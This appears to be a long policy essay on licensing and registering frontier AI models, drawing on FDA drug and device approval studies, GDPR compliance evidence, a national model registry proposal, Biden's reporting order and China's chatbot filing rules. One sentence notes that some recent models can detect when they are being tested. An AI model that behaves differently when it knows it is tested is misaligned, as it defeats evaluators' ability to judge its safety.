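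In the model, an official watches a drug's trial results arrive and decides when to approve it. Waiting annoys patients who want the drug. Approving a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation, and withdrawing the drug later does not repair the damage. So the official approves only when the estimated harm is below the value of approval by some margin, which is larger while the official is still in doubt.

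The official becomes less uncertain about the danger as trial results come in. If s is the variance of the official's initial estimate of the danger, v is the noisiness of the trial results and t is the time elapsed, the remaining variance is 1 / (1/s + t/v).

The initial doubt, s, is the sum of officials' doubt about the drug and their doubt about the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each is 1 for a newcomer, so s is 2. Officials know more about a company that has submitted many drugs, so their doubt about it is only 0.2 and s is 1.2. Suppose also that v is 1, with time in years, and that, for simplicity, officials approve a drug when their doubt falls to 0.4. The newcomer waits 24 months and the familiar company waits 20, although their drugs are equally good and their trials went equally well.

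In the full model, a company whose products are somewhat more dangerous than average may still get faster approval than an unknown company, because officials know what to expect from it.

Coming early to a market also helps. Patients press harder for a first treatment than for a later one, so officials have less reason to hurry the later drug, even if it is better. Large companies often arrive first because they can more easily afford to open new markets. Any delay also hurts a small company more in proportion to its assets, as with the 30-day wait in the earlier example.

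In this model, an official never has to reject a drug, but some drugs are never approved. This is close to what the FDA actually did. It called a drug "not approvable", and the company could always send more data. A start-up could run out of money while its application was still formally open.

Drug review times fit the theory fairly well. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010) covers 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and later approved by the FDA. The later a drug came in the order of treatments for its disease, the longer the FDA took to review it. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order was associated with an extra 3.6 months of review. Differences between diseases strongly influenced this pattern and differences between companies did not, which is the reverse of what one would expect if companies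 had been buying favours.

*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* examined 766 drugs from 1979 to 2000 and attributed large companies' advantage mainly to familiarity and early entry. The familiarity effect was stronger after companies merged, presumably because the merged company had two histories with the FDA. Neither study is an experiment, and a late drug may have a slow review for reasons the researchers could not measure. Both had data that could have revealed capture, but neither found it to be the main cause.

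The 2010 paper also reports that the fees the FDA has charged companies since 1992 to pay for more reviewers did not change the gap between early and late drugs. Hiring more staff at an AI agency might likewise shorten everyone's wait without helping newcomers catch up.

The regulator's familiarity with a developer would probably matter more for AI than early entry. A few developers would each submit several models a year, while a newcomer would be submitting its first. The early-entry advantage depends on separate diseases with separate groups of patients, whereas general-purpose models compete across many uses. The safeguards in the 2023 proposals, such as conflict-of-interest rules and rotating officials between posts, would not reduce the advantage of familiarity. Rotation might put newcomers at a greater disadvantage if officials who move take their knowledge of small developers with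 them, while everyone at the agency knows the big ones.

### Going first with a medical device

Medical devices show the opposite pattern to drugs. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in review than the devices that followed it. This implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that such a delay costs at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

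The delay seems to affect which companies are willing to go first. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern found that the share of financially constrained companies was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among followers. The approval process may not explain the whole difference, because a company that is short of money might avoid new kinds of device for other reasons. Stern attributes the longer reviews to uncertainty about regulation, not to the novelty of the technology. The pioneer has to find out what evidence the FDA wants for a new kind of product, and followers can then submit the same kind of evidence.

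Under AI licensing, the first developer to apply with a new dangerous capability would have to wait while officials worked out how to test it. A start-up with one original idea and a year's cash could not fund itself through that wait. A regulator could shorten the wait by publishing its test requirements before anyone applied, if it knew enough to write them.

Patents run from the date of filing, so a longer assessment leaves a medical device maker less time to sell its device under patent. Governments could compensate the maker by extending its protection. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, describes a new economic model of the EU's device rules, which estimates that three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13 per cent. An AI developer depends much more on being a few months ahead of its rivals,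 and no government can extend that lead by law.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Stern compared devices that faced the same kind of review. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the review became lighter. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. For most Class III devices, a company needs clinical evidence and full approval, at an average cost of $75 million according to a survey of mostly young companies. For Class II, it usually has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million. For Class I, it generally only has to register its factory. Both averages are much higher than the $10 million licence in the earlier illustration.

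The FDA sometimes moves a type of device, such as soft contact lenses, to a lower class with lighter rules. Rogers compared these types with similar ones that had not moved, and measured how much the two groups diverged afterwards. The groups had followed similar trends before the moves, and companies found the moves hard to predict, which makes it more likely that the lighter rules caused the difference.

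| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Companies new to the FDA | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Established companies entering that type of device | A fivefold increase | No effect |
| Patent filings | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but not clearly distinguishable from chance in the preferred comparison |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No clear change | Fell |

The 600 per cent increase is from a small base. Each type of device attracted 0.1 new companies a year before the change and 0.7 after it, which is equivalent to going from one a decade to seven. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, puts the increase at 2.3 new devices a year for each type, with roughly 30 per cent from new entrants. Most of the added competition therefore came from companies that already sold other devices and could now enter each other's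 markets.

Even so, the biggest increases in innovation came from smaller companies with less experience of the FDA. Rogers infers that knowledge of how to get a device approved stays inside the companies that have done it, and gives them an advantage with every regulated product they make. Older companies would therefore benefit from knowing the regulator better, in addition to the familiarity effect Carpenter describes, in which the regulator knows them better.

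When devices moved from Class II to Class I, the price of outpatient procedures that used them fell by 32 per cent, and patients seem to have gained from competition. The devices apparently became safer too. Rogers's explanation is that FDA clearance had given companies a defence in court, and without it they had more to fear from lawsuits. Large companies therefore made safer products, while small ones, which could go bankrupt instead of paying, improved less.

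The safety result is the least certain part of the study. Fiedler noticed that the FDA's injury database began to include manufacturers' reports only in 1996, around when many of the devices changed class, so counts from before and after are hard to compare. Rogers also measured serious injuries as a share of all reports, which should be less sensitive to this problem, and reached a similar conclusion. This supports the result but does not settle it, because the mix of reports may also have changed.

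This evidence is a weak case for leaving the newest AI models unreviewed. Rogers studied established devices that the FDA already considered among the safer ones in their class. He found that lighter rules could increase the risk when companies and doctors were still discovering how a device could fail, and frontier models are at that stage. His results support a licence that officials relax as a type of model becomes familiar. For example, an agency might require a full review of the first models able to find software flaws on their own, and three years later require only registration for models with that ability.

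If an AI licence protected its holder against lawsuits, it would weaken the remedy that Senator Hawley preferred to a new agency. This protection would be worth most to large developers, which have the most money to lose in court.

### Compliance costs without a licence

A rule can reduce competition even if it does not require companies to get a licence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how companies collect and use personal data. Companies do not need a licence under the GDPR, but those that break it risk a fine of up to 4 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

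Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, video hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. These vendors often receive data about a site's visitors, so each one is a legal risk to the site. During 2018, the researchers used software that posed as a user in France to visit more than 27,000 leading websites and record which vendors each site contacted. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the use of vendors fell by 15 per cent. Sites were more likely to keep the leading vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent.

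Websites dropped small vendors even though the EU had not banned any, perhaps because a big vendor offered a better product or seemed legally safer. A disclosure law could affect small AI developers similarly, since a bank worried about its own liability may prefer a developer whose compliance department it already knows. A licence could help a small developer by showing the bank that the government had examined its model and found it acceptable, a reassurance the GDPR did not provide when it took effect.

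Johnson and colleagues found that overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, though the advertising part of the market was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Small vendors may have suffered no lasting harm, or websites may have noticed that nobody was enforcing the law, since regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for over a decade, so even after returning to its old level, it could have been lower than it would otherwise have been.

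Sites with few European visitors cut more vendors than sites with many. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because of how the fines were designed. A company with little European business could still be fined 4 per cent of its total revenue. An AI developer with few customers in a country with strict rules might stop selling there for the same reason.

A study of mobile apps estimated much larger effects. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47 per cent. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell nearly as much. If that is right, the law also kept out apps that people would have used, because developers can't tell in advance which of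 their apps will succeed.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google itself had removed many of the apps. Google announced in December 2017 that it would clear out old apps, and its store lost more than 116,000 in a single day well before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, whose developers faced the same law, had no comparable drop. The objection seriously weakens the claim about a third of all apps, but it doesn't refute the whole study, because Google's store lost another 750,000 apps between mid-May and October, when both the clean-up and the GDPR could have been responsible.

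Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in eleven said they had finished an app and then decided not to launch it, and one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. Google's clean-up cannot explain these answers, so they may be the best evidence in the study. More than a third also said they did not know enough about the details of the law, which is probably most difficult for companies without a lawyer.

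*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimated that the GDPR reduced the profits of affected companies by 8 per cent on average and by almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* reviewed the wider literature and found that most studies reported harm to firms. It also noted that researchers struggle to find companies untouched by the law for a fair comparison.

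The GDPR is a better guide to AI licensing proposals that would cover small companies than to those that would not. It covers almost every business with European customers, however small. The Blumenthal-Hawley plan, which had no exemption for small companies, would have been similar. A licence that starts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would not apply to an app developer, although it might make the licensed model the developer uses more expensive.

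### Would an FDA for AI work?

The FDA's methods depend on features of the drug business that AI may lack. Carpenter and Ezell note that a molecule stays the same after approval, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. A customer can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to new software, and either change may alter the risk. Officials would have to decide which changes create a new product. If every change did, thousands of small companies that adapt other people's models would need approval, usually without access to the developer's confidential information about the model.

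Measuring the risk is harder still. Suppose a drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case, and doctors will look for it because liver damage is a well-known side effect. No similar trial can measure the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic, because the event may happen once or never, and testers may not have thought of the way it would happen.

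Carpenter and Ezell compare the usual method of attacking a model to find its flaws with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests missed the danger because they did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Some recent models, unlike drugs, can also detect that they are being tested.

Officials also need to know that a product exists. A secret drug is hard to sell in America, because insurers generally won't pay for a product that isn't on their lists. AI has no equivalent of the insurers, though the owners of data centres could report the largest training runs. Close supervision can also take a lot of labour. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

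Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works partly because an industry has few companies, though they stress that nobody has proved this. Large companies have departments that deal with the regulator, which makes the companies easier to observe. If they are right, it would be harder for a licence to both inform the government and open up the market, because each successful entrant would make the industry more competitive but harder to observe.

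A small laboratory that discovers a molecule can leave the FDA approval process to a bigger firm. AI start-ups could get their inventions to market through similar deals with licensed developers, but those incumbents would control relations with the regulator and probably with customers.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, but they don't regard this as permanent. Congress gave the government power to remove bad drugs from sale in 1906, required evidence of safety in 1938 and required proof that drugs worked in 1962. Over those decades, scientists learned how to run proper trials. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could learn in the same way through reporting duties. They admit that a severe enough accident could happen before regulators have learned what they need to know.

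*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and bases its scheme on aircraft regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines each new type of plane throughout its development. Under the AI version, a developer planning a run above a large compute threshold would need a training authorisation. Its application would include a timetable, the planned safety and security measures, and estimates of how the model's capabilities would grow. During training, officials would list requirements for that particular model, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. A developer whose experiments succeeded would receive a card stating where and how it could deploy the model.

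This would fill much of the gap that ControlAI's scheme leaves between the training plan and the first product. Officials would know roughly what the developer expected at each stage and could compare it with what happened. They would still have to trust the developer not to use the model secretly and internally, and *Certified Safe* lists this unsanctioned use first among its five main challenges. The others are writing a complete list of requirements, designing reliable experiments, the weakness of compute as a filter, and keeping the burden on developers low.

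The proposal cites American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024 while operating more than ten million flights a year. That extraordinary record leaves out accidents abroad. The FAA also certified Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing, whose engineers knew the plane best. An AI agency that let developers plan their own experiments would also be tempted to defer to them on safety, and its staff would have less experience in their field than the FAA's have in aviation.

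Writing a separate list of requirements for each model would also put newcomers at a disadvantage. A developer with five certified models could guess most of what the sixth list would contain, while an entrant would have no earlier lists and no prior contact with the officials. Publishing old lists would help entrants considerably. But *Certified Safe* also calls for the agency to keep developers' information secure to protect competition, and a detailed list might show rivals what a model can do. The agency would have to decide how much of each list to withhold, and incumbents would have an incentive to ask for more secrecy than they needed.

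*Certified Safe* recommends that any regulator consider estimating a model's capabilities at checkpoints during training, to learn whether progress is predictable enough to manage. This part of the design does not need a licence, because a government could ask every developer that registers a large training run for these estimates years before deciding whether it wants a veto.

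## A national registry and the US reporting rule: information without permission

A government might learn a lot about frontier models without the power to refuse any of them. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed this in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published in July 2023, two months after Altman asked the Senate for licences. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They complained that policymakers knew only what the companies chose to tell them, and wanted governments to start by recording who was building the largest models. The United States briefly tried part of the idea after President Joe Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to report some of the same facts.

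### What a developer would file

The developer would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model or the data. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, restates the plan and adds to the list the tests the developer has run and the risks it knows about. The developer would not have to run any particular test or reach any particular score.

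A form of this kind would not have revealed that Massengill's medicine was poisonous, because the company had never tested it. An official could have noticed the missing test and asked why, but couldn't have ordered the company to run one, and the medicine would still have gone on sale.

Only the government would see the filing. Hadfield compares this to tax, where officials see a company's commercial details without publishing them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a much fuller design that Hadfield co-wrote, lists some dangers of publication. Test results could show criminals how to misuse a model, the address of a data centre could help a saboteur, and developers that could see one another's progress might race harder. The public could look up only whether a model was registered. Entrants therefore couldn't use the registry to learn which dangers to test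 for, whereas the public database in the Blumenthal-Hawley plan would have helped them.

The 2023 proposal put the threshold at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then the most capable model. Hadfield explains that this marked the limit of officials' knowledge, not an estimate of where danger begins, and she expected it to change as the technology did. Anderljung and colleagues wanted their threshold to track danger, and suggested that it should fall over time. If the registry's threshold rises with the frontier, a company that stays two years behind the leaders never has to file, which helps new entrants. But officials then get no filings from developers such as DeepSeek, which match older frontier models at low cost.

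McKernon and colleagues turned the idea into numbers. A developer would have to register a model that passed any one of these thresholds:

- 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training computation
- 10<sup>14</sup> tokens (short pieces of text) of training data
- 10<sup>12</sup> parameters active while the model runs
- 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, for a model trained mainly on data about a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or shown to make work in that field easier

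Hadfield's claim that open-weight models fall below the proposed frontier, because they are considerably smaller than GPT-4, is out of date if size is measured by training computation. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and McKernon and colleagues put its training data at 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, Meta used about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it, roughly twice outsiders' estimates for GPT-4.

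Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it, and would check or correct the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration during development, but decided that early filings would be less reliable and that developers would waste time describing models they never released. They concede that a model can do harm before release, and want governments to examine models earlier in the long run. Waiting until release could leave some models unregistered. Anthropic, for example, might not have had to register Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 but held back from the public.

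### Buyers and the off-switch

Customers would do most of the registry's enforcement. Hadfield and colleagues wanted to make it unlawful to use an unregistered model as well as to deploy one. Employers already have to check that new workers may legally work in the country, and banks have to check that business customers are properly registered. Similarly, a company that bought access to a large model would have to check the registry or risk a fine. Foreign developers would need to register too, or they would have no lawful business customers.

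McKernon and colleagues add a public search page, digital certificates and fines based on developers' annual turnover. They expect the system to work best when both sides are businesses, because prosecuting everyone who uses a chatbot would be a poor use of public money.

If buyers have to check that a model's registration is valid, officials can cut the model off from its business customers by suspending the registration. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". She suggests that a customer's software might check the registration with every request it sends the model, so a suspension could take effect almost at once. The switch would work well on a model that runs in its developer's data centre, but much less well on downloaded weights. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs an open-weight model for its own purposes should have to check.

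### A licence that officials grant automatically

The 2023 proposal would let officials remove a developer from the registry for an inadequate or deceptive filing. This penalty enforces the duty to inform, so a developer could avoid it by filing a complete and honest report, however dangerous its model was.

Hadfield's off-switch is different because it would let officials veto a model after release if they found a serious enough risk, even if the developer had been completely honest. McKernon and colleagues distinguish licensing schemes as ones that take effect before a product goes on sale and include a way to remove it from the market. The off-switch provides the second feature. Since releasing a model without a valid registration would be unlawful, a registry with this power amounts to a licence that officials grant automatically and can later withdraw.

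An automatic licence is still much lighter than the ones proposed to the Senate. A developer could sell its model as soon as it had filed, and officials would need a reason to stop it. If the agency was short of staff, developers would have to wait for an ordinary licence, but registered models would stay on sale. This matters most to an entrant running out of money. The advantage would disappear if officials could suspend a model simply because they hadn't finished reading its form. The law would have to specify how serious a risk must be to justify a suspension and how long a suspension could last without a hearing.

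Like any veto, the switch would give developers a reason to hide dangerous capabilities or avoid looking for them. It could also reward whoever reported first. In Hadfield's example of when officials might use the switch, one developer discloses a dangerous capability that others have not yet tested for. If officials suspended the others' models until they had been tested, the first developer would have the market to itself for a while. Large companies with big testing teams would probably be first more often than small ones. Because filings are secret, the suspended developers might not know what to test for. Officials could prevent the worst of this by telling every developer about the danger before suspending anyone, if there were time.

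McKernon and colleagues insist that the registry is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they also say it would make other rules possible, including licensing, restrictions on who may use the most powerful models, and compulsory on-off switches.

### Biden's executive order

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models. The companies would have to describe their training activities and security, say who held the model weights, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone with a very large computer cluster would have to report its location and computing power.

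Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. The department therefore justified the rule largely on military grounds. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and other equipment would want to build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing the models and how reliable they were.

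The order set the reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models and 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. For clusters it was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, a thousand times ControlAI's threshold for a compute licence. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, could train a model past the general threshold in under twelve days. The cluster reports would also have helped officials notice companies that failed to report a model, since officials would have had reason to question an owner with that much hardware and no declared training run.

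In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed making the reports quarterly. Companies would notify the bureau by email of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.

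A developer that planned well ahead would have given officials up to six months' notice of a training run, but one that decided quickly could have given none. Suppose a developer decided on 20 April to start a 100-day run on 1 May. The April notification had been due on the 15th, so the bureau would first hear of the run on 15 July. Even if it sent questions that day, the answers would not be due until 14 August, six days after the run ended.

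The rule's reporting schedule was even less suited to discoveries about a finished model. Anthropic's first notification after its staff began using Mythos Preview widely would have been due on 15 April 2026, eight days after the company announced the model. The bureau would probably have known about the training run from earlier notifications, but not about the run's results unless it had asked at the right time.

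The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had asked the bureau to make companies report unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. McKernon and colleagues thought that quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers and reveal little more about safety than less frequent ones. The two positions are compatible, because a company could confirm routine facts twice a year and still report a dangerous discovery within a week. For Mythos Preview, the duty to report within a week would have been far more useful than the twice-yearly confirmation.

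The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and described all of them as "well-resourced". It expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total but did not convert this into dollars. If 15 companies split those hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or eight weeks of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost each company about $67,000 a year. The bureau certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses. It defined these as businesses with revenue of at most $47 million a year, and they usually cannot get access to so much computing power.

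### What the government received

The bureau had already sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House said in a fact sheet that the administration was compelling developers to report vital information, especially safety test results. The proposed rule confirms that some companies completed the survey, but does not specify which ones, how many, or what they disclosed. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence. According to the bureau, all or virtually all models in use that September were still below the general threshold, so the answers probably dealt largely with plans.

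President Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The bureau had not finalized its rule, so the quarterly reports never began. If Congress had created the reporting duty by statute, a new president could not have abolished it by executive order.

The United States has therefore conducted one survey but has not operated a working registry. Frontier developers answered the bureau's questions because the law required them to, although the bureau had no power to block their models. People outside the government do not know whether the answers were complete or whether anyone in government learned something useful from them.

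### What each duty asks of an agency

Cuéllar also contributed to the feasibility study by Guha and colleagues, which is more cautious about registration than his proposal with Hadfield and O'Reilly. It examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and finds that each requires officials to have more expertise than its supporters tend to assume.

| Duty | What the agency has to do | How it can burden smaller developers |
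|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Decide which facts are useful, make them comparable and check them | They have fewer people to do the paperwork, and updates to their models may take longer |
| Registration | Define which models count, check the entries and find developers that have not filed | Demanding forms favour large organisations and can discourage open-source projects |
| Licensing | Set standards in advance, judge applications, decide which updates need a new licence and revoke licences | Costly requirements keep entrants out, and incumbents may capture the agency |
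| Auditing | Settle what to measure, find skilled auditors and make sure they are independent | Audits are expensive |

Some of the evidence on disclosure comes from the government's own record. An earlier executive order required federal agencies to publish lists of how they used AI. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published one, and Customs and Border Protection at first left its facial recognition system off its list. Large agencies found it easier to comply than small ones, which suggests that small companies would also struggle, although agencies, unlike companies, don't risk losing customers when they fall behind on paperwork.

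Registration can fail without enforcement. Sponsors of clinical trials must record their results in a federal database, and late reports can bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day. In one sample, almost 55 per cent of trials had broken the reporting rules, yet officials avoided punishing anyone. Hedge funds, however, seem to have misreported less after they had to register. A frontier registry would be much easier to police than thousands of clinical trials if only 15 companies had to file, but not if the threshold for registering were low. Guha and colleagues note that Hugging Face, a website for sharing open models, hosted more than 120,000 of them. If only 1 per cent had to be registered, officials would have 1,200 forms to check.

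Licensing requires officials to do all this and also decide what is safe enough. The Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, so a government agency can license some AI products. Officials can test how well a device for reading scans serves its known purpose, but they can't test a general-purpose model for uses nobody has thought of yet.

Audits could give officials an independent check on what developers report, though Guha and colleagues found that no American agency had the resources to audit AI. Private auditors could do the work, but the government would have to ensure they were accurate and independent of the companies they examined.

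The study recommends first filling gaps in what officials know, for example by requiring reports of harmful incidents, and advises against a new super-agency for AI. A registry would make these reports more useful by helping officials tell whether two of them concern the same model.

### What registration would cost an entrant

Hadfield writes that registration should ideally not be "a major burden on developers, large or small". A developer that can pay for a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including a new entrant, can easily pay for the form itself. The $67,000 estimate is less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly $100 million that such a run cost at 2023 prices, and less than 1 per cent of the $10 million licence in the earlier illustration.

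The lower threshold for high-risk fields is harder to defend on these grounds. A training run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would have cost only about $100,000 in 2023. If a small cybersecurity company took the bureau's average time to complete its filing, registration would cost two-thirds as much as training the model. McKernon and colleagues urge regulators not to overburden small organisations. A one-page form for these models would solve most of the problem, though officials would learn less about them.

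Buyers could be a bigger problem for entrants than the registration form. A buyer searching the registry would find no entry for a model too small to need registration, or for a large model whose developer had illegally failed to register it. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to reassure big customers by guaranteeing that a model is either registered or exempt. A bank may trust that guarantee more readily from Google than from a start-up, much as websites favoured the leading vendors after the GDPR took effect. The government could reduce this risk cheaply by letting developers list their exempt models too.

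A suspension would cost far more than either. An incumbent with several models could keep selling the others, but an entrant with one product would lose all its income. The entrant in the earlier illustration would lose about $4 million in 30 days, about sixty times the estimated cost of its filing. Investors would account for that risk even if officials never suspended a model.

Registration also takes developers little time and money, partly because nobody checks the filings. Verifying them would require inspections or audits, which would take developers more of both. Guha and colleagues add that demanding rules could leave the government knowing less. Much of what is known about large models comes from researchers and open-source projects, who might stop their work if they had to register like companies.

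Regulators could spare entrants by registering companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Officials could then ask a company like the imaginary Larch about everything it was working on, including the small model in which it had tested its best new method. Small developers would not have to file, so officials would receive nothing from a little-known company about to overtake the large ones.

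## China and India: government permission before public release

China requires developers to register their public AI services, and since 2023 officials have tested many of these services before accepting the registration. China's system is probably the closest any large country has come to the licence Altman proposed to the Senate, but it has no compute threshold, and officials use it mainly to control the content of models' output. India told platforms in March 2024 to get the government's permission before offering unreliable AI models, then dropped the requirement two weeks later.

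### From registration to approval

In 2021 and 2022, China became the first country to bring in detailed, binding rules on common uses of AI, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024). One set of rules, in force from March 2022, created an algorithm registry. It covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that pick the next video in an app, if the service could sway public opinion or help people to organise. The provider had ten working days after launch to submit a description of the algorithm and its own assessment of it. This was registration rather than advance permission, because users already had the product when officials heard of it.

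Similar rules followed in January 2023 for software that generates text, voices or images. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), explains that these rules apply to companies that supply the technology as well as those that offer it to users. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its own app and website and once as a supplier to business customers.

On 10 July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued interim measures on generative AI together with six other agencies, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures took effect on 15 August and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a provider that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the existing algorithm registry, but does not mention approval.

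In practice, the CAC added a second, much harder procedure. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through it between April and June 2024. They described the older registry as largely a formality. Under the new procedure, they said, the authorities test the model directly, often several times. One lawyer said that "practice started first" and that formal law might follow.

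A lighter procedure, registration, applies to products built on someone else's filed model. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, distinguish registration, which mainly creates a record, from filing, in which the regulator issues an official number if it is satisfied.

| Procedure | Who uses it | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry (2022) | Providers of recommendation or generative services that could influence the public | Check the paperwork |
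| Generative AI filing (2023) | Companies offering the public a model they have built or adapted | Test the model and can withhold acceptance |
| Product registration | Companies whose product calls a model that has already completed filing | Record the product at the local office |

Scholars have disagreed about whether China licenses AI. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan concluded that officials had turned registration into something more like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, while Zhang's description fits the older registry. A developer can't lawfully launch a public chatbot until the filing is complete, and officials can refuse to complete it, so the filing works as a licence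 to release.

### One chatbot's application

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. It needs the full filing because it developed the model itself. It would also need one if it had fine-tuned another company's model, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* by AppInChina, a consultancy that helps companies with the process. If the start-up had connected its app to a filed Alibaba model, it could probably have used the lighter registration. A chatbot for its own employees would generally need neither.

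Cedar first talks informally with the Shanghai office of the CAC. No rule requires this, but every company does it, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions. Cedar then enters its algorithm in the older registry. AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?* puts that step at up to 40 working days, or about two months.

Cedar does the security assessment itself, following a national standard (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) that sets requirements for training data, the model and safety measures. Cedar submits a self-assessment report, its service agreement with users, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

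According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the test set must have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Cedar also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer prevent Cedar from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything remotely political. If each of the 3,000 questions takes ten minutes to write and check, the work will take 500 hours, or about three months of one employee's time. A company with thousands of employees could easily spare that time, but Cedar might have only one person who can do the work.

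Next, Cedar creates accounts so that the provincial authorities can try the chatbot before the public does. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC contracts out the testing. If the testers dislike the results, Cedar adjusts the model and they test it again. The application also goes to the central CAC in Beijing, but Bit Wise's sources disagree about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the documents. Practice may differ between provinces.

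In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 entries and found that filing a model usually takes two to five months, and registering a product two or three. Cedar could wait four to seven months if it completes the two filings one after the other. The wait may be shorter in Beijing, where officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months and were giving companies one-on-one guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

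By the end, officials know a fair amount about how Cedar labelled its training data and a great deal about how the chatbot answers sensitive questions. They learn this late, because Cedar must finish the model before submitting it.

It is less clear what officials learn after a model's release. Qian found that the public lists show model families rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as one entry and most updates do not appear. Nobody could have used the lists to anticipate R1, which surprised people worldwide in January 2025. The CAC itself may know more. Pi and colleagues describe a duty to update filings within 10 to 20 working days, and Bit Wise found that officials stay in contact with companies after launch.

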